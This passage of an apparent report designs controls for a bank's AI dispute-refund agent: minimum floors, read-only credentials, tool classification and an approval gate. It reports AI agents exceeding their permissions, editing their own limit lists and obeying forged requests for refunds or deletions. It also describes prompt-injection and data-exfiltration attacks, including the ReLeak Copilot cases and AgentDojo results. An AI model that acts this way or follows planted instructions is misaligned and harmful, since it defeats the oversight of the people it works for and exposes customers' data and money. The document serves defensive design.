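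The Commission has since proposed legislation on the same subject, the Cloud and AI Development Act of 3 June 2026. The Act would establish four assurance levels for cloud sovereignty, according to Jones Day's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026). The European Parliament's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed it as legislation in progress when updated on 18 November.

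### Averages and minimum floors

If the bank judges a control layer by its average score across the eight criteria, a high average can hide a serious failure. Suppose each criterion is scored from 0 to 5, and the control layer earns 5 on seven criteria and 0 on revocation. Its average is 35 ÷ 8, or about 4.4, even though nobody can stop the agent. A rival control layer that scores 3 on every criterion averages only 3.0, but staff can stop its agent. An attacker who took over the agent in the higher-scoring system could keep paying out refunds day after day while the bank accurately recorded each payment.

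Giving revocation a larger weight doesn't solve the problem. If revocation has weight *w* and scores 0 while everything else scores 5, the average is 5 × (1 − *w*). With a pass mark of 4, the control layer fails only if *w* is more than one fifth. The bank would also want the control layer to fail if it lacked an audit log or an approval gate, but eight criteria cannot each have more than a fifth of the total weight. With equal weights, a pass mark above 4.375 would catch any single zero, but it would also reject a control layer that scored 4 on everything.

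The bank sets a minimum for each criterion and releases the agent only if the control layer meets all of them, so strength in one area can't make up for a gap in another.

Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation* argues for floors in finance. It responds to a consultation on twelve sound practices for adopting AI, run by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators. Certavixx objects that presenting the practices as a menu encourages institutions to offset weakness in some with strength in others. It wants the Board to name a few failings that nothing can offset: unrestricted access to customer funds, unbounded use of tools, the lack of an unalterable audit trail, and an untested emergency stop. Certavixx is a vendor and may gain from stricter demands for evidence, but anyone can check the arithmetic behind its argument. Its wording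 on the emergency stop is also well chosen, because it means an untested stop fails the floor just as a missing one does.

The Commission's cloud framework has drawn a similar complaint. CISPE, a trade association of European cloud providers, attacks the weighted score in *No Such Thing as “75% Sovereign”* (2025) as "an average of weighted averages" that leaves room to hide weaknesses. It argues that a service is either sovereign or it isn't. CISPE's members compete with the American companies that it expects the score to favour, but it is right about the score taken alone. A provider with no marks for operational sovereignty and full marks for everything else would still score 85%.

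The Commission also sets a minimum SEAL for each objective, rejects bids that miss any of them, and uses the score to compare the bids that remain. Under the 2026 guidance, a provider's overall SEAL is the lowest it reaches on any objective, so the provider with the 85% score would be rated SEAL-0. The tender, which the Commission values at 180 million euros, required at least SEAL-2. *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (European Commission, 2026) reports that three of the four winners reached SEAL-3. The fourth, led by the Belgian company Proximus, reached SEAL-2 with a service that includes Google Cloud technology operated by EU companies.

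The tender also showed how hard it is to set minimum requirements. The Commission concluded afterwards that SEAL-4 is not a relevant standard today, because Europe depends on foreign chips and hardware. If it had treated sovereignty as all or nothing, as some people want, it might have had nobody to buy from. It also found that checking bidders' self-assessments took a lot of work and that it should have standardised the evidence. A bank can avoid some of that work by telling vendors at the start which documents and demonstrations it will accept.

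The bank shouldn't copy the Commission's weights. The Commission gave legal sovereignty only 10% because the procurement procedure already had safeguards in that area, but the bank's purchasing rules may have none.

A badly chosen floor can block a useful agent over a trivial defect, and vendors have little reason to improve once they clear it. The bank can limit these problems by applying each floor only when it matters. Even a read-only refund agent sends dispute files to the vendor's model, so the control layer must pass the identity, permissions and jurisdiction criteria before the first file is sent. Enforcement, approvals, audit records and stopping become floors when the agent gets access to the payment system. Exit can remain a graded score until the bank has cut its dispute team so far that it can't handle disputes without the agent.

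### Owning the model or owning the controls

None of these floors requires the bank to own the model, though some writers think it should. *A Framework for Institutional AI Resilience* grades control in three tiers. The highest, genuine control, requires authority over the hardware, the data and the weights. Conditional control means running a model on the institution's own machines under a licence that someone else can revoke. The essay's example is Meta's licence for Llama 3.3, which Meta can terminate for any breach. Dependent control, the lowest tier, means renting a model from a vendor.

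The author applies the tiers to four layers (computing hardware, models, data and tooling) and gives the whole workflow the rating of its weakest layer. The bank might have genuine control of its dispute files and conditional control of its tooling, but it rents the model and the hardware, so the refund agent is rated dependent.

One independent author proposed the tiers and expects to be wrong about some specifics. The rule that a system rates only as high as its weakest layer is good at exposing overlooked dependence. For example, a bank that stores its files at home still loses control of them when each prompt sends a file to the vendor.

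The tiers are still a poor test for release because they leave out the approval gate. Owning a model doesn't guarantee control of it either. OpenAI held the weights of the models that broke into Hugging Face but noticed too late to stop them.

The strongest recent evidence for ownership is the US Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026, which required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an article by Alan Rozenshtein, reports that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so the order shut the models down worldwide. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) identifies the models as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and calls this use of export control law unprecedented. The European Commission (2026) had warned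 nine days before the order, when it proposed its cloud and AI law, that "unilateral decisions by third-country actors" could disrupt services.

Storing dispute files in Europe would not have protected a European bank that used either model. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that the weights of such models stay on servers in the United States and only access to them crosses the border. Commerce eased the block, and both models were available again on 1 July, nineteen days after the order.

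If the refund agent had run on one of these models, the bank would have lost the agent's drafts, but no refund would have gone astray. If an officer needs ten minutes to handle a dispute from scratch, 400 daily disputes take 67 staff hours, compared with 20 when the agent prepares them. Over the twelve full working days of the shutdown, the bank would have needed about 560 extra staff hours. The interruption would have been expensive, but a bank can prepare for it with trained staff or a second model. A hospital that relied on an agent to spot dangerous test results would have more reason to want a model that nobody could withdraw.

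In Lawfare, Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities, so a second vendor would have been an adequate fallback this time. A broader order could apply to every American vendor at once. A bank that fears this needs a fallback that comes from another country or runs on the bank's own machines.

A Dutch university of applied sciences has tried an arrangement between renting and owning AI. *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (Huijts and Suilen, 2025) describes a six-month pilot with 300 users at Fontys ICT. The school sent students' and staff's requests through its own gateway instead of letting them go directly to AI companies. The gateway controlled who could use which model, capped spending and gave priority to servers in the EU. Users had to acknowledge the risks before using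 a model hosted in the United States. For sensitive work, the gateway could send requests to models on the school's own hardware. The team could usually add a model within hours, and it reports no privacy incidents.

Before building the gateway, the team compared it with self-hosting. It rated both high on data sovereignty but self-hosting low on feasibility, because the hardware and staffing would have taken resources from teaching and research. These ratings are the builders' judgements of their own project. The pilot also involved people using models through a chat window or a programming interface, so it is weak evidence about agents that move money.

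The school's technical team decided informally which models to add to the gateway and who could use them, with no documented criteria or approval chain. Huijts and Suilen concluded that an institution needs a named person or committee with authority over such decisions. A bank would likewise need a named owner for each threshold and limit. The gateway software was a commercial product from Portkey, and it recorded usage but not content. A bank that bought a similar product would have to assess the vendor against the eight criteria too, and would need a fuller record that included the amount and payee of each refund.

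An institution that owns its model also gives up some quality. Even the essay that favours ownership describes a "capability tax", since for some work the leading vendors' models are measurably better than anything an institution can run itself. Self-hosting can also be less secure if a small team at the bank has to patch and defend servers that a large vendor's specialists would otherwise look after. How much less secure depends on the team, and neither Fontys nor the essay provides a measurement. If a weaker model makes more mistakes with refunds, or a poorly defended server lets an attacker in, the bank's independence from its vendor will have harmed its customers.

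Release therefore requires the bank to own the control layer, while owning the model is one possible way to meet the exit criterion. The essay recommends starting with a gateway in any case, and suggests sending the same work to an old and a new model and comparing the results before switching. The bank would have to do this in advance for any fallback, because its record of good refund proposals applies only to the model that made them. A replacement brought in overnight would have to start again with an officer approving every refund.

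## Making read-only access hold

The refund agent starts in read-only operation, but a bank can easily believe the agent has read-only access when it doesn't. Suppose the bank instructs the agent to change nothing, and it changes nothing in its first month. The bank would see the same behavior if the agent's login let it make changes in the payment system but nothing had yet prompted it to do so.

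### Why an instruction is not a limit

A language model reads its instructions as text, in the same stream as the customer's complaint and the merchant's reply. The line "do not change any record" makes the model less likely to make a tool call that changes one, but it has no effect on the payment system that receives the call. *ContextCov* (2026) describes the instruction files that programmers write for coding agents as passive text. Agents can break these instructions when the instructions conflict with the material they are working on, or when a long session dilutes them.

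*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) measured how much such instructions help. Three models faced 200 tasks designed to tempt them to use tools outside their role. In one task, a supposed chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override its access controls and issue a 5,000-dollar refund. With no guidance on permitted tools, the models chose a forbidden one in 48.5% to 68.5% of tasks. A prompt that listed every permitted tool and banned the rest cut this to 4% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Uppala then put a program between the models and the tools. It hid the forbidden tools and refused any call to them, and the rate fell to zero.

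A bank should expect lower rates than these because the three models are small by current standards and the main test forced them to pick a tool. When Uppala let them decline, Haiku made no tool call on 99% of the requests that its permitted tools couldn't satisfy. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) tested 15 models whose read-only instructions banned deletion, using a forged message that told them to delete files. The models issued a delete call in 1.76% of 7,500 trials. One older model, GPT-4.1-mini, made 120 of the 132 calls, and 12 models made none.

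A good model with a clear instruction will therefore usually obey it, and the instruction takes so little effort that it is worth keeping. But the bank can't calculate its largest possible loss if the model only usually obeys. Leong's 12 clean models were tested on 50 attack prompts, while an attacker can keep writing new ones, and the vendor may replace the model.

Instructions are even weaker when the agent can edit its own settings. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) begins with a real case in which a user asked an agent to create a file. The user's home folder was off limits, so the agent added it to its own list of permitted locations and then saved the file. In the paper's experiment, a recent OpenAI model with no safeguards loosened a protected limit on 25 of 72 ordinary requests, taking the shortest route to what users had asked for.

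Hossain and Mahmud then tried two written bans. A ban that named the protected settings stopped every request that used those names, but made no difference when the user only described a goal, such as reaching the agent from a laptop on the same network. A ban that described the forbidden effects worked better against requests that described a goal than against those that named the settings. A check inside the tool that saves settings did much better than either ban. In 167 cases across two models, the models attempted a protected change in 65, and the check blocked them all. The experiment used only six wordings for each type of request, so the percentages are rough. The check also covered only that one tool, and an agent with a command line could have rewritten the settings file directly.

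The limit therefore has to be in a credential that the agent can't change. When the refund agent produces a tool call, ordinary software attaches the agent's credential and passes the call on. The receiving system then checks what the credential permits. If the bank never issued the agent a credential for the payment system, that system rejects even a correctly written refund request. Only a bank administrator can change this, using an account that the agent can't reach. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies likewise advise developers to prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges.

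The agent must not be able to read anyone else's credentials either. PocketOS lost its database because its coding agent found a key in an unrelated file. An agent that can read a stored password may be able to do whatever the password's owner can, so the bank has to search the case system for passwords and keys that staff have pasted into notes.

### Listing and classifying the tools

The bank first needs a list of every tool the agent can call, and it can't simply copy the vendor's. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) points out that under MCP the server supplying the tools also declares what they are, and that the program running the agent typically offers all of them to the model, including any the server adds later. So a vendor's overnight update could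 give the refund agent a tool for issuing goodwill credits. The six agencies recommend an approved list of tools and versions, which would block the new tool until bank staff had examined it.

Staff then classify each tool as a local read, an external read or a write. A local read retrieves information from the institution's own systems and has no effect outside them. An external read sends a request outside those systems to retrieve information. Writes include anything that changes a record, sends a message or spends money.

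Software should assume that an unclassified tool can change data. *Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) describes a personal assistant built this way. MCP lets a tool carry a label marking it as read-only, and Lambert's code holds every call to a tool without that label until the user confirms it. This protects against a forgotten label but not a false one. Lambert wrote the tools and could trust their labels, whereas a bank would be relying on its vendor's labels.

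A tool's name can also be misleading. A tool called "query database" can change data if it accepts any database command, because some commands delete records. Opening a message may mark it as read, and a colleague may then overlook it. Staff have to check what each tool can do with any input it accepts, and replace general tools with narrow ones such as "show the transactions on this card for these dates".

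Fetching a web page is an external read and needs tighter control than a local one, because the address a program sends to request the page can include other data. Text planted in a dispute file could tell the agent to open a page on the attacker's site with the customer's name and card number added to the address. The attacker would then find both in the site's logs. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) warns that this can happen in the background, for example when software loads an image, so the user may never notice.

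A list of trusted sites helps only partly, because many legitimate sites redirect visitors to other addresses. OpenAI also found strict lists impractical for general browsing, since people who see frequent warnings learn to click through them. Its agents automatically fetch only exact addresses that an independent web crawler has already seen in public, because these are unlikely to contain a user's private data. For any other address, the agent tries a different site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI doesn't claim that this check makes a page trustworthy, and a page that passes can still contain planted instructions.

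### Sixty-nine tools from a test suite

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) applies this classification to AgentDojo, a public test suite. In AgentDojo, agents do office, travel, banking and chat tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material the agents read. Shavit used the descriptions of its 69 tools to classify 44 as local reads, 24 as writes or outward actions, and one, which fetches web pages, as an external read.

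The November 2026 study tested a way of checking an agent's tool calls. Before the agent reads anything, a model writes a plan of what the task should need, using only the user's request and the list of tools. Ordinary code then compares each of the agent's calls with the plan. In one task, a user asks who else is invited to a networking event, and the plan contains only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description includes a planted instruction to email an attacker. When the agent tries to send the email, the code blocks it because the plan doesn't include sending email.

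Plans are incomplete, so the checks also block legitimate work. Shavit therefore tried a read-only rule that lets local reads skip the checks but still applies them to web fetches and writes. The results below cover 76 tasks that Shavit kept out of the design work.

| What the code checks | Attacks that succeed, with or without the rule | Legitimate tasks blocked without the rule | Legitimate tasks blocked with the rule |
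|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.7% | None | None |
| Whether the tool is in the plan | 9.6% | 16.2% | 8.8% |
| The tool and its inputs | 4.3% | 16.2% | 8.8% |
| The tool, its inputs and the order of steps | 2.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

Exempting local reads nearly halved the number of blocked tasks in two of the designs without letting more attacks succeed. But when Shavit also exempted the web fetch tool, one of 69 tools, under the strictest design, the attack success rate rose from 2.0% to 5.8%.

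In the table, an attack counts as successful only if the checks miss its first harmful step, meaning a write or a web fetch. If malicious local reads count too, attack success under the strictest design rises from 3.3% to 11.4%. Many attacks begin with a search of the user's email, which the rule allows. Shavit argues that these searches can be ignored because they do no harm until the agent sends the results somewhere, and the checks still cover sending. Shavit acknowledges that the checks would miss an attack that could leak data through local reads alone.

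The percentages come from logs of a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which Shavit replayed on the assumption that a blocked agent would not find another route. In a small live trial with the newer GPT-5.2, the agent followed none of 20 planted instructions, so the checks had no attacks to stop. The agent kept all 24 of its write tools throughout, so the study doesn't measure how safe a read-only agent is. It does support treating web access separately from local reads, because a web address can carry data out whichever model is used.

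At the bank, the classification might look like this:

| Tool | Class | Treatment in read-only operation |
|---|---|---|
| Open the assigned dispute file | Local read | Available, one file at a time |
| Look up card transactions | Local read | Available for the disputed card and dates |
| Fetch a merchant's web page | External read | Removed |
| Save a note in the dispute file | Write | Removed; the officer's screen displays the draft |
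| Issue a refund | Write | Removed, with no credential for the payment system |
| Write to the customer | Write (outward action) | Removed, with no credential for the messaging system |

People are most likely to argue over the entry for saving notes, since drafts have to be stored somewhere. If the agent saves them in the dispute file, it needs permission to change dispute files, and could then alter the evidence the officer relies on. The bank can avoid this by having the agent only return text, which separate software displays and stores.

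### Identity, data and network

Once the tools are classified, the bank gives the agent its own login with only the permissions in the table. The six agencies suggest separating roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". If the bank later lets the agent submit refunds for approval, it can create a second login for that job and leave the first unchanged. To demote the agent, staff would revoke the second login, and the agent could still produce drafts using the first.

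For the card ledger, the bank can choose between a read-only database role and a copy of the data. A read-only role is an account that the database permits to retrieve rows but not to add, change or delete them. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, an administrator can make an account's sessions read-only by default, but anyone using the account can switch that default off, so the administrator has to withhold the permission to write. Databases can also store small programs that run with their creator's permissions. An account that can't write may still be able to change data by running one of these, so the administrator must also withhold permission to run any that write.

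A copy gives stronger separation because the agent has no connection to the live ledger, and the bank can leave out columns the agent doesn't need, such as full card numbers. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a related design for scientific computing. A small read-only service follows the records of running jobs and streams their status to AI agents as events, so the agents can diagnose failures.

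The drawback of using a copy is that it can be out of date. At 400 refunds a day, the agent prepares 50 an hour, so if the copy refreshes hourly, the agent may draft up to 50 refunds without seeing the latest payments. If a customer complained twice that morning, the agent could draft two refunds for the same charge. Whichever option the bank chooses, the payment system should check the live ledger for duplicates before any refund goes out.

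The agent's software should get a new access token, or temporary key, for each dispute that opens only that dispute's file. If the case system holds a year of disputes, at 400 a day over 250 working days, an unrestricted token would open 100,000 files. A narrow token also limits what prompt injection can do, because a customer who plants an instruction in a complaint can reach little beyond their own file. A dishonest merchant could still obtain the customer's details, which are in the file.

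This works only if the agent starts each dispute with nothing left over from the last one. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined four widely used open-source agents and found that all of them mixed trusted and untrusted material in a shared context. They also warn that planted text can persist in an agent's long-term memory and influence what it does later. If the refund agent remembers yesterday's files, it can reveal their contents even when its token covers only today's file.

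Limits on outgoing network traffic provide a second barrier if a tool does more than described. The refund agent needs to reach only the ledger copy, the case system and the vendor's model, so a firewall can block all its other connections. If officers sometimes need a merchant's published refund policy, a separate program with no access to customer data can fetch the page and save it for the agent. Some industrial plants go further and use hardware that lets data flow in only one direction.

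The restriction has to cover every outbound channel. Pirch and colleagues note that if a firewall controls web browsing but not email or chat, an attacker will use those instead. Of the four agents they studied, only NemoClaw fully filtered network traffic, and none had complete system logging. A bank's vendor may do better than these general-purpose assistants, which people run on their own machines, but the bank should still ask to see both the filtering and the logging working.

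Finally, the bank logs every read. Unlike a wrong refund, a leak doesn't show up in the ledger, so without this log the bank couldn't tell which customers to warn. The six agencies recommend recording which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. The case system and the database should write these entries, not the agent. Each entry should include the time, the agent's identity, the dispute it was working on and the records it opened. Copying the records' contents into the log would create a second store of confidential data to protect.

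If each dispute takes ten reads, the agent generates a manageable 4,000 log entries a day. A simple rule can search them for the clearest sign of trouble, which is the agent opening one customer's records while working on another customer's dispute.

### What a read-only agent can still do

Even with all of this in place, the agent can show confidential information to the wrong person inside the bank. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails, chats and files. It shows employees only what they already have permission to see, but security experts worry about how much that includes, John (2026) reports in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*. A salary spreadsheet in a badly protected folder may go unnoticed for years until an assistant can find it in seconds.

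An agent with its own login can also reveal files to people who lack permission to see them. *GreyZone* (2026) gives the example of a collaboration agent that may read private information to help one user but must not disclose it to another. If the refund agent can open any dispute and any officer can question it, an officer could ask about a neighbour's spending. The software should release an answer only if the officer also has permission to see the file. Hospitals need the same check when an assistant has read-only access to patient records.

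Data can also leave the institution. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, December 2026) disclosed three ways to steal company data that Copilot can access. Simonovich works for Cato Networks, which sells protection against such attacks. In each case, the attacker sent an email containing hidden instructions, and the recipient didn't have to open it or click on anything. When the recipient later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieved the email along with other material and followed the instructions. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that the data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code.

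Microsoft fixed the three flaws between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real attacks that used them. The case still matters to a bank that relies on its vendor's safeguards, because one of the barriers that failed was a documented block on outgoing traffic, and a similar flaw called EchoLeak had come to light a year earlier. The refund agent is exposed in the same way because it reads outsiders' material alongside confidential records. Removing its web tool doesn't help if the screen that displays its drafts loads images from the internet.

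A read-only agent can do harm through wrong advice even if it leaks nothing. Officers enter refunds by hand in read-only operation, so a bad draft costs money whenever an officer trusts it. An attacker can try to cause this by putting a false claim in a letter, such as that the merchant has already agreed to refund 900 dollars. If the agent repeats the claim and the officer pays, the agent's limits don't reduce the loss, because the payment goes out under the officer's authority. The six agencies recommend that agents show where key parts of a response came from. If the draft linked the claim to the customer's letter, the officer could see that the merchant had never confirmed it.

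The agent's output can also trigger an action that nobody chose. PromptArmor's *Threat Intelligence* describes how this happens in chat apps such as Slack and Telegram, which fetch a preview of any link in a message. If a planted instruction gets an agent to write a link with private data in its address, the app sends the data out as soon as the message appears. Displaying the refund agent's drafts as plain text, with no live links or images, prevents this.

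The bank's own software can create the same problem. Suppose the display software stores each draft in a field called "recommended refund", and an old overnight program pays whatever is in that field. The agent then controls payments even though its login can't open the payment system. Checking the agent's permissions would not reveal this, so staff have to trace each draft beyond the screen to every program that reads it.

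## Building the approval gate

If the refund agent is read-only, officers have to enter every payment by hand. To spare them that work, the bank gives the agent a second login that can submit refunds but can't pay them. The control layer keeps the payment credential and uses it only for refunds that pass the approval gate.

Suppose a customer complains that a shop charged her 180 dollars twice for one coat. The agent reads the dispute file, finds both charges and prepares a refund, which then goes through eight steps:

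1. The agent proposes the refund as a structured action.
2. A policy check outside the model answers that the refund is allowed, needs approval or is denied.
3. If it needs approval, the gate saves the proposal and holds it.
4. An officer sees the exact action, the evidence and the effects.
5. The officer approves those details, and the approval expires after a set time.
6. The gate checks the permissions and the facts again.
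7. The payment system pays the refund.
8. Software that the agent doesn't control writes the audit record.

### The proposal and the policy check

The agent's proposal is a tool call with fields for the dispute number, the amount, the payee and the reason. It has no field for risk, because if the agent could mark its own refunds as low-risk, it would be choosing which ones people check, and the bank should make that choice.

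The policy decision point then applies the bank's rules and marks the proposal as authorized, needing approval or denied. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) includes the same three-way check in a method for specifying and governing business agents. The log records every proposal and decision, including denials. A run of denials may be the first sign of an attack or a fault, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to prioritise denied actions when they review incidents.

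Under Song's method, an agent may not get around a denial by using another tool or agent. If the gate denies a $180 refund, the refund agent might propose a goodwill credit for the same amount. The bank's rule therefore has to limit the money that reaches the customer, whichever tool sends it.

The policy check also needs facts, such as whether the bank has already refunded the coat. A carelessly written program may report "no refund" both when a search finds no earlier refund and when the search fails because the ledger is down, although only the first result supports paying. Song's method labels each piece of evidence as found, empty, failed or out of date. A failed search never counts as a "no", so the agent must stop and name what is missing, or pass the case to a person. An empty result counts as a "no" only if the source covers the cases in question.

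Song's worked examples are constructed, so they explain the design but don't measure how many bad actions it stops.

### Checking the reason as well as the rules

A refund can satisfy every rule and still rest on a false reason. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, therefore add a consistency check. The agent submits a proposed action with a written justification, and the action runs only if both checks pass:

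E(i, s, P) = Policy(i, s, P) ∧ Consistency(i, J, ŝ)

Here i is the proposed action, s is the true state of the institution's systems, P is the set of rules, J is the agent's justification, and ŝ is the state as the agent sees it. Each check returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and ∧ means "and". The control layer carries out the action if E is 1 and does nothing if E is 0.

He and Yu give the agent a version of the state in which stand-in names replace identifying details, and only the control layer can translate them back. At the bank, the agent could propose a refund to "the card in this dispute" without seeing the card number, so it would have no way to name an account outside the dispute.

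He and Yu built a prototype for managing cloud computers. If an agent proposes shutting down a server because it is overloaded, the consistency check looks up the load and, if it is only 15%, blocks the shutdown. The bank's version would block a refund for a double charge if the ledger showed only one charge.

The formula compares the justification with what the agent saw, whereas the prototype compares it with live measurements. The bank should follow the prototype on this point and use the live ledger, because the agent's copy may be out of date.

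To test the prototype, He and Yu ran 10,000 simulated proposals for operations such as shutting down servers and changing access rights. Of these, 7,500 were routine and 2,500 were unsafe or inconsistent with the facts. The unsafe ones came from deliberately provoking a simulated AI model. The policy check stopped 93% of the 2,500, or 2,325, and the consistency check stopped the other 175. All the routine proposals ran. The median delay was 12.4 milliseconds, and 95% of proposals took no more than about 21.7 milliseconds. An officer's three-minute review takes thousands of times longer, so the delay is no reason to leave these checks out.

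The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because He and Yu assembled the test proposals as well as the gate, and every unsafe proposal either broke a written rule or contradicted something the system could measure. Many bad refunds do neither. If a customer falsely claims that a parcel never arrived and the agent accepts the claim, the refund is within the limits and the reason matches the file. The consistency check would miss this because it can only test reasons against facts in the bank's own systems.

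The design also has no "needs approval" result. The bank can add one by running both checks first, rejecting whatever fails, and then deciding whether a person must approve what is left. The coat refund passes both checks because it is within the limits and the ledger shows two identical charges. It then goes to an officer because the bank hasn't yet released any class of refund from human approval.

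### Sorting actions by risk

The bank has to decide in advance which actions get which answer, and it can sort them by the six agencies' criteria of impact, likelihood and reversibility. Impact is the harm a wrong action would do. The likelihood of error often depends on the case. A double charge is easy to see in the ledger, but it is harder to judge whether a coat arrived damaged. Reversibility covers whether the bank can undo the action, how quickly, and at whose expense. The bank may be able to take back a mistaken refund, but it can't fully undo the effect of a letter wrongly accusing a customer of fraud.

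Before any release decision, the bank's list might begin like this:

| Proposed action | Impact if wrong | Likelihood of error | Can the bank undo it? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the assigned dispute file | Low | Low | Nothing to undo | Allowed |
| Refund 180 dollars for a double charge | Moderate | Low | Usually | Needs one officer |
| Refund 180 dollars for damaged goods | Moderate | Higher | Usually | Needs one officer, who must open the merchant's reply |
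| Refund 2,500 dollars | High | Depends on the case | Sometimes | Needs two officers |
| Pay an account outside the dispute | High | High | Rarely | Denied |
| Raise the refund ceiling | Very high | High | Not after money has gone out | Denied |

Pegasus AI Studio, the scientific computing system with the read-only monitoring service, has a simpler scheme that people already use. Thareja and colleagues describe its three settings. In "assist" mode, the agent proposes changes and the user makes them. In "approve" mode, the default, the agent makes changes itself but asks before the riskier ones. In "autopilot" mode, it acts without asking.

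By default, the agent can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. It must ask before it submits a workflow, which uses shared computers, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. It must also ask before it writes anywhere else in the user's home folder, because a change there could alter the agent's own permission settings. A bank that sorted actions only by size would miss the risk of such changes, since a one-line edit to a settings file can matter more than a large payment.

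Thareja and colleagues haven't moved any class of actions to autopilot because they first want evidence that the agent can perform those actions reliably without human correction. They built a short questionnaire to collect this evidence but had no responses to analyse when they wrote the paper. Most users so far have been the system's developers and their collaborators, so the case studies show that the settings work but not how well they suit a wider group.

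The bank shouldn't copy the way Studio enforces these settings. The prompts come from permission features inside the coding agents, and the agents run with the user's credentials. If an attacker took over an agent's software, the agent might skip the prompt and still have the user's access.

Commercial products often don't sort actions so finely. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared five of them with 21 research and open-source systems. The commercial agents tended either to interrupt users with frequent requests or to let an AI reviewer decide, with little explanation or control for the user. Twelve of the other 21 systems used fixed software checks or asked the user. Fixed checks suit the bank better than an AI reviewer because staff can read the rule that sent the coat refund to an officer.

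### When to require a second officer

A second review costs as much as the first but catches fewer mistakes, because the first officer has already caught most of them. The earlier calculation assumed that 2% of proposed refunds are wrong, that an officer catches 80% of those, and that a review costs 2 dollars. On these figures, one officer's review of a 180-dollar refund prevents an average loss of 2.88 dollars, so the review is barely worth doing.

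The first officer misses 20% of the mistakes, which leaves 0.4% of refunds wrong. If a second officer catches 80% of those, the second review is worth its cost for refunds above 2 ÷ (0.004 × 0.8) = 625 dollars. But the second officer may relax if they see that a colleague has already approved the refund. If they catch only half of the remaining mistakes, the break-even point rises to 1,000 dollars. The bank can limit this effect by hiding the first decision until the second officer has made theirs. It may also want two officers for smaller refunds where it suspects staff are colluding with customers.

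The six agencies suggest approval by several AI agents for moderate stakes, and by a person as well for high stakes. Copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement adds less assurance than a second officer's would. Under the rule for withheld authority, agreement between agents can't replace an officer's approval until the bank has released that class of refund.

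The bank needs to limit total refunds as well as single ones, since 20 refunds of 45 dollars cost as much as one of 900. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) built an approval gateway with such a limit in *Approve What, Exactly?*. By default, it requires a new approval once a user's agents have taken five actions or spent 200 dollars within ten minutes. The refund agent prepares about eight refunds in ten minutes, so the bank would have to raise both the action and spending limits. Otherwise ordinary work would trigger new approvals, and officers couldn't use them to tell an unusual day from an ordinary one.

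### Holding the refund and showing it to an officer

The gate now saves the coat refund and puts it in an officer's queue. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes how to do this. The system stores the tool's name, its inputs and a risk assessment, and gives the agent a reference number. The agent can work on the next dispute while it waits. If the officer approves, the system continues from the stored copy, so no detail can change in between. If the officer refuses, the agent receives the reasons.

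Song recommends two automated tests of the approval step. One checks that the agent's run stops before it has any outside effect. The other simulates an approval and a rejection, and checks that the system responds correctly to each.

The queue needs a limit, because officers who face a long queue have less time for each case. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten agent runtimes, the software in which developers build and run agents. In the seven where they could measure it, nothing limited how many approval requests an agent could raise during a run. In five of those seven, a single turn by the model produced 20 requests. Their own gateway allows three pending requests per user and locks an agent out after three denials. The bank would need a higher limit, but it should stop accepting proposals if the agent suddenly submits 200 in an hour.

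On the officer's screen, the coat refund might look like this:

| What the officer sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Refund 180.00 dollars to the card ending 4417 | The saved proposal and the case system |
| Two charges of 180.00 dollars from the same shop, 40 seconds apart | The live ledger |
| No earlier refund of either charge | The live ledger |
| Approval will pay the customer, close the dispute and send a standard letter | The bank's list of what a refund triggers |
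| "The shop charged twice for one coat." | The agent, with a label marking it as unverified |

The agent writes only the last row. If it wrote the whole screen, the officer would be approving the agent's description of the refund and couldn't catch anything it left out. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as approvers. When the models saw the agent's description, they caught 30% of harmful actions. When they saw a card that the gateway built from the action itself, they caught 98%. They also refused 16% of harmless actions that resembled harmful ones, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so the percentages don't predict how officers would do, but they do support keeping the agent's text off most of the screen.

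In its experiments, the same team found no measurable benefit from having users approve on a separate phone rather than on a trusted screen on the agent's own computer. The bank can therefore focus first on who determines what the approval screen shows. But an attacker who had taken over the agent's computer could still interfere with a screen on it, so the officers' approval software should run elsewhere.

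### Approving this refund and nothing else

Kodathala and colleagues set two conditions for an approval to provide any protection. Someone who has taken over the agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action that runs. For the second condition, they draw on European payment rules, which require the authentication code for a remote payment to be tied to the amount and payee the customer sees when authorising it. Changing either invalidates the code.

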